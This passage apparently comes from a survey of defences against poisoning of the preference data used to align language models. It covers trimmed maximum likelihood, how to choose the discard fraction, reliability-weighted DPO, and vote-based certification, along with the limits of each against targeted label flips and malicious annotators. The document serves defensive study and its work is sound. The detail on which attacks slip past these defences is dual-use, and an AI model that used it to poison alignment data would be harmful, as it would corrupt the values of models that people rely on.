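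The first step is trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward model that best fits some subset containing a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs. Finding the best subset is hard, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the model and keeping the pairs that fit best. Suppose eight of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and an attacker flips two of the votes for A. The data now contain six votes for A and four for B. Removing the two that fit worst leaves six against two, or 75% for A, which is close to the honest 80%. With no attack, the same rule would remove both honest votes for B and leave a unanimous result, so this method also has a clean bias.

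The second step depends on how well the data cover the possible features. With good coverage in every direction, the method trains a policy on the estimated reward, and the loss in reward compared with the best policy is nearly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, the method chooses a policy that does well even under the worst of a set of plausible rewards. The loss is then proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, depending on the assumptions. Under the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ bound, the number of flips has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the guaranteed loss.

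The strongest result covers few flips when there are many features. If features have length at most 1 and each example is a single response, it requires the average squared feature difference in the weakest direction to be at least 5ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. The average squared length of a feature difference is at most 4, so with 384 features the average in the weakest direction is at most 4/384 ≈ 0.010. The theorem can therefore cover at most 0.2% of the labels, or 333 of 160,000. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods in a simulated grid world and leave language models to future work.

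### Choosing K

A defender has to choose K without knowing the number of flips. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, the defence discards good data. The defender generally can't determine the right K from the data alone. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that learning from a fixed dataset is generally impossible without knowing the corrupted fraction. Even when the learner knows that fraction, some loss proportional to it is unavoidable in the linear setting the paper studies.

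Yang and colleagues tested values of K from 0% to 32% against a targeted attack that flipped 20% of the labels. In each run, they picked the value that brought the model closest to the clean policy on 500 held-out pairs. The best value for Trim-K alone was 0% in eight of nine runs, but with the penalty it was 32% in eight of nine. The K that works best is therefore a poor estimate of the number of flips, and a defender without a clean policy couldn't choose it this way.

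The choice of K made little difference once the penalty was in place. On the Stanford data, the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.074 to 0.039, and raising K from 0% to 32% reduced it further to 0.036.

A developer could instead base K on who was able to change the labels. If at most four annotators might be malicious, K should be the number of pairs labelled by the four who labelled the most. In the safety dataset with 70 annotators described earlier, four annotators could control nearly 6% of the data. In the experiments, the penalty did more harm than good at about that level. Limiting how many pairs each annotator labels would reduce K without changing the training method.

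### Weighting each label and voting

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each label is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1, and replaces the model's probability p for the observed label with $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$. A weight of 1 keeps the label, ½ removes its influence and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO, lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and repeats.

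Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose the true parameters are known and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not. If the more likely answer has a probability of 90%, the best possible test misjudges the label 10% of the time. We can be confident of classifying all n labels correctly only if the margins exceed about log n. For 160,000 pairs, that is a margin of about 12, or a probability of 99.9994% for the more likely answer.

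Luo and colleagues' main theorem allows a fixed share of flips, which may depend on the features, and shows that the method finds the flips with large enough margins as the dataset grows. But the theorem requires the initial DPO model to already point in nearly the right direction. A targeted attacker tries to prevent this, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of flips can do so if they depend on the features.

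The method did well against random label flips when used to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the trained model's responses scored higher on a separate reward model in 55.1% of comparisons with a model trained by DPO on clean labels. For ordinary DPO on the flipped labels, the figure was 34.5%. The method flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. It mostly reduced the weight of suspicious labels without reversing them, a setting that the theorem doesn't cover.

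Voting can protect the generated text directly. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition aggregation to language models. It splits the HH-RLHF preference data into 20 parts and trains a model on each with DPO. In tests of whether responses stay harmless, the basic method certified the first 20 to 26 tokens against one altered example. These certificates don't require a log-linear policy or an initial model that points in the right direction. But the tests covered at most nine altered examples, and a vote among 20 models cannot certify more than ten.
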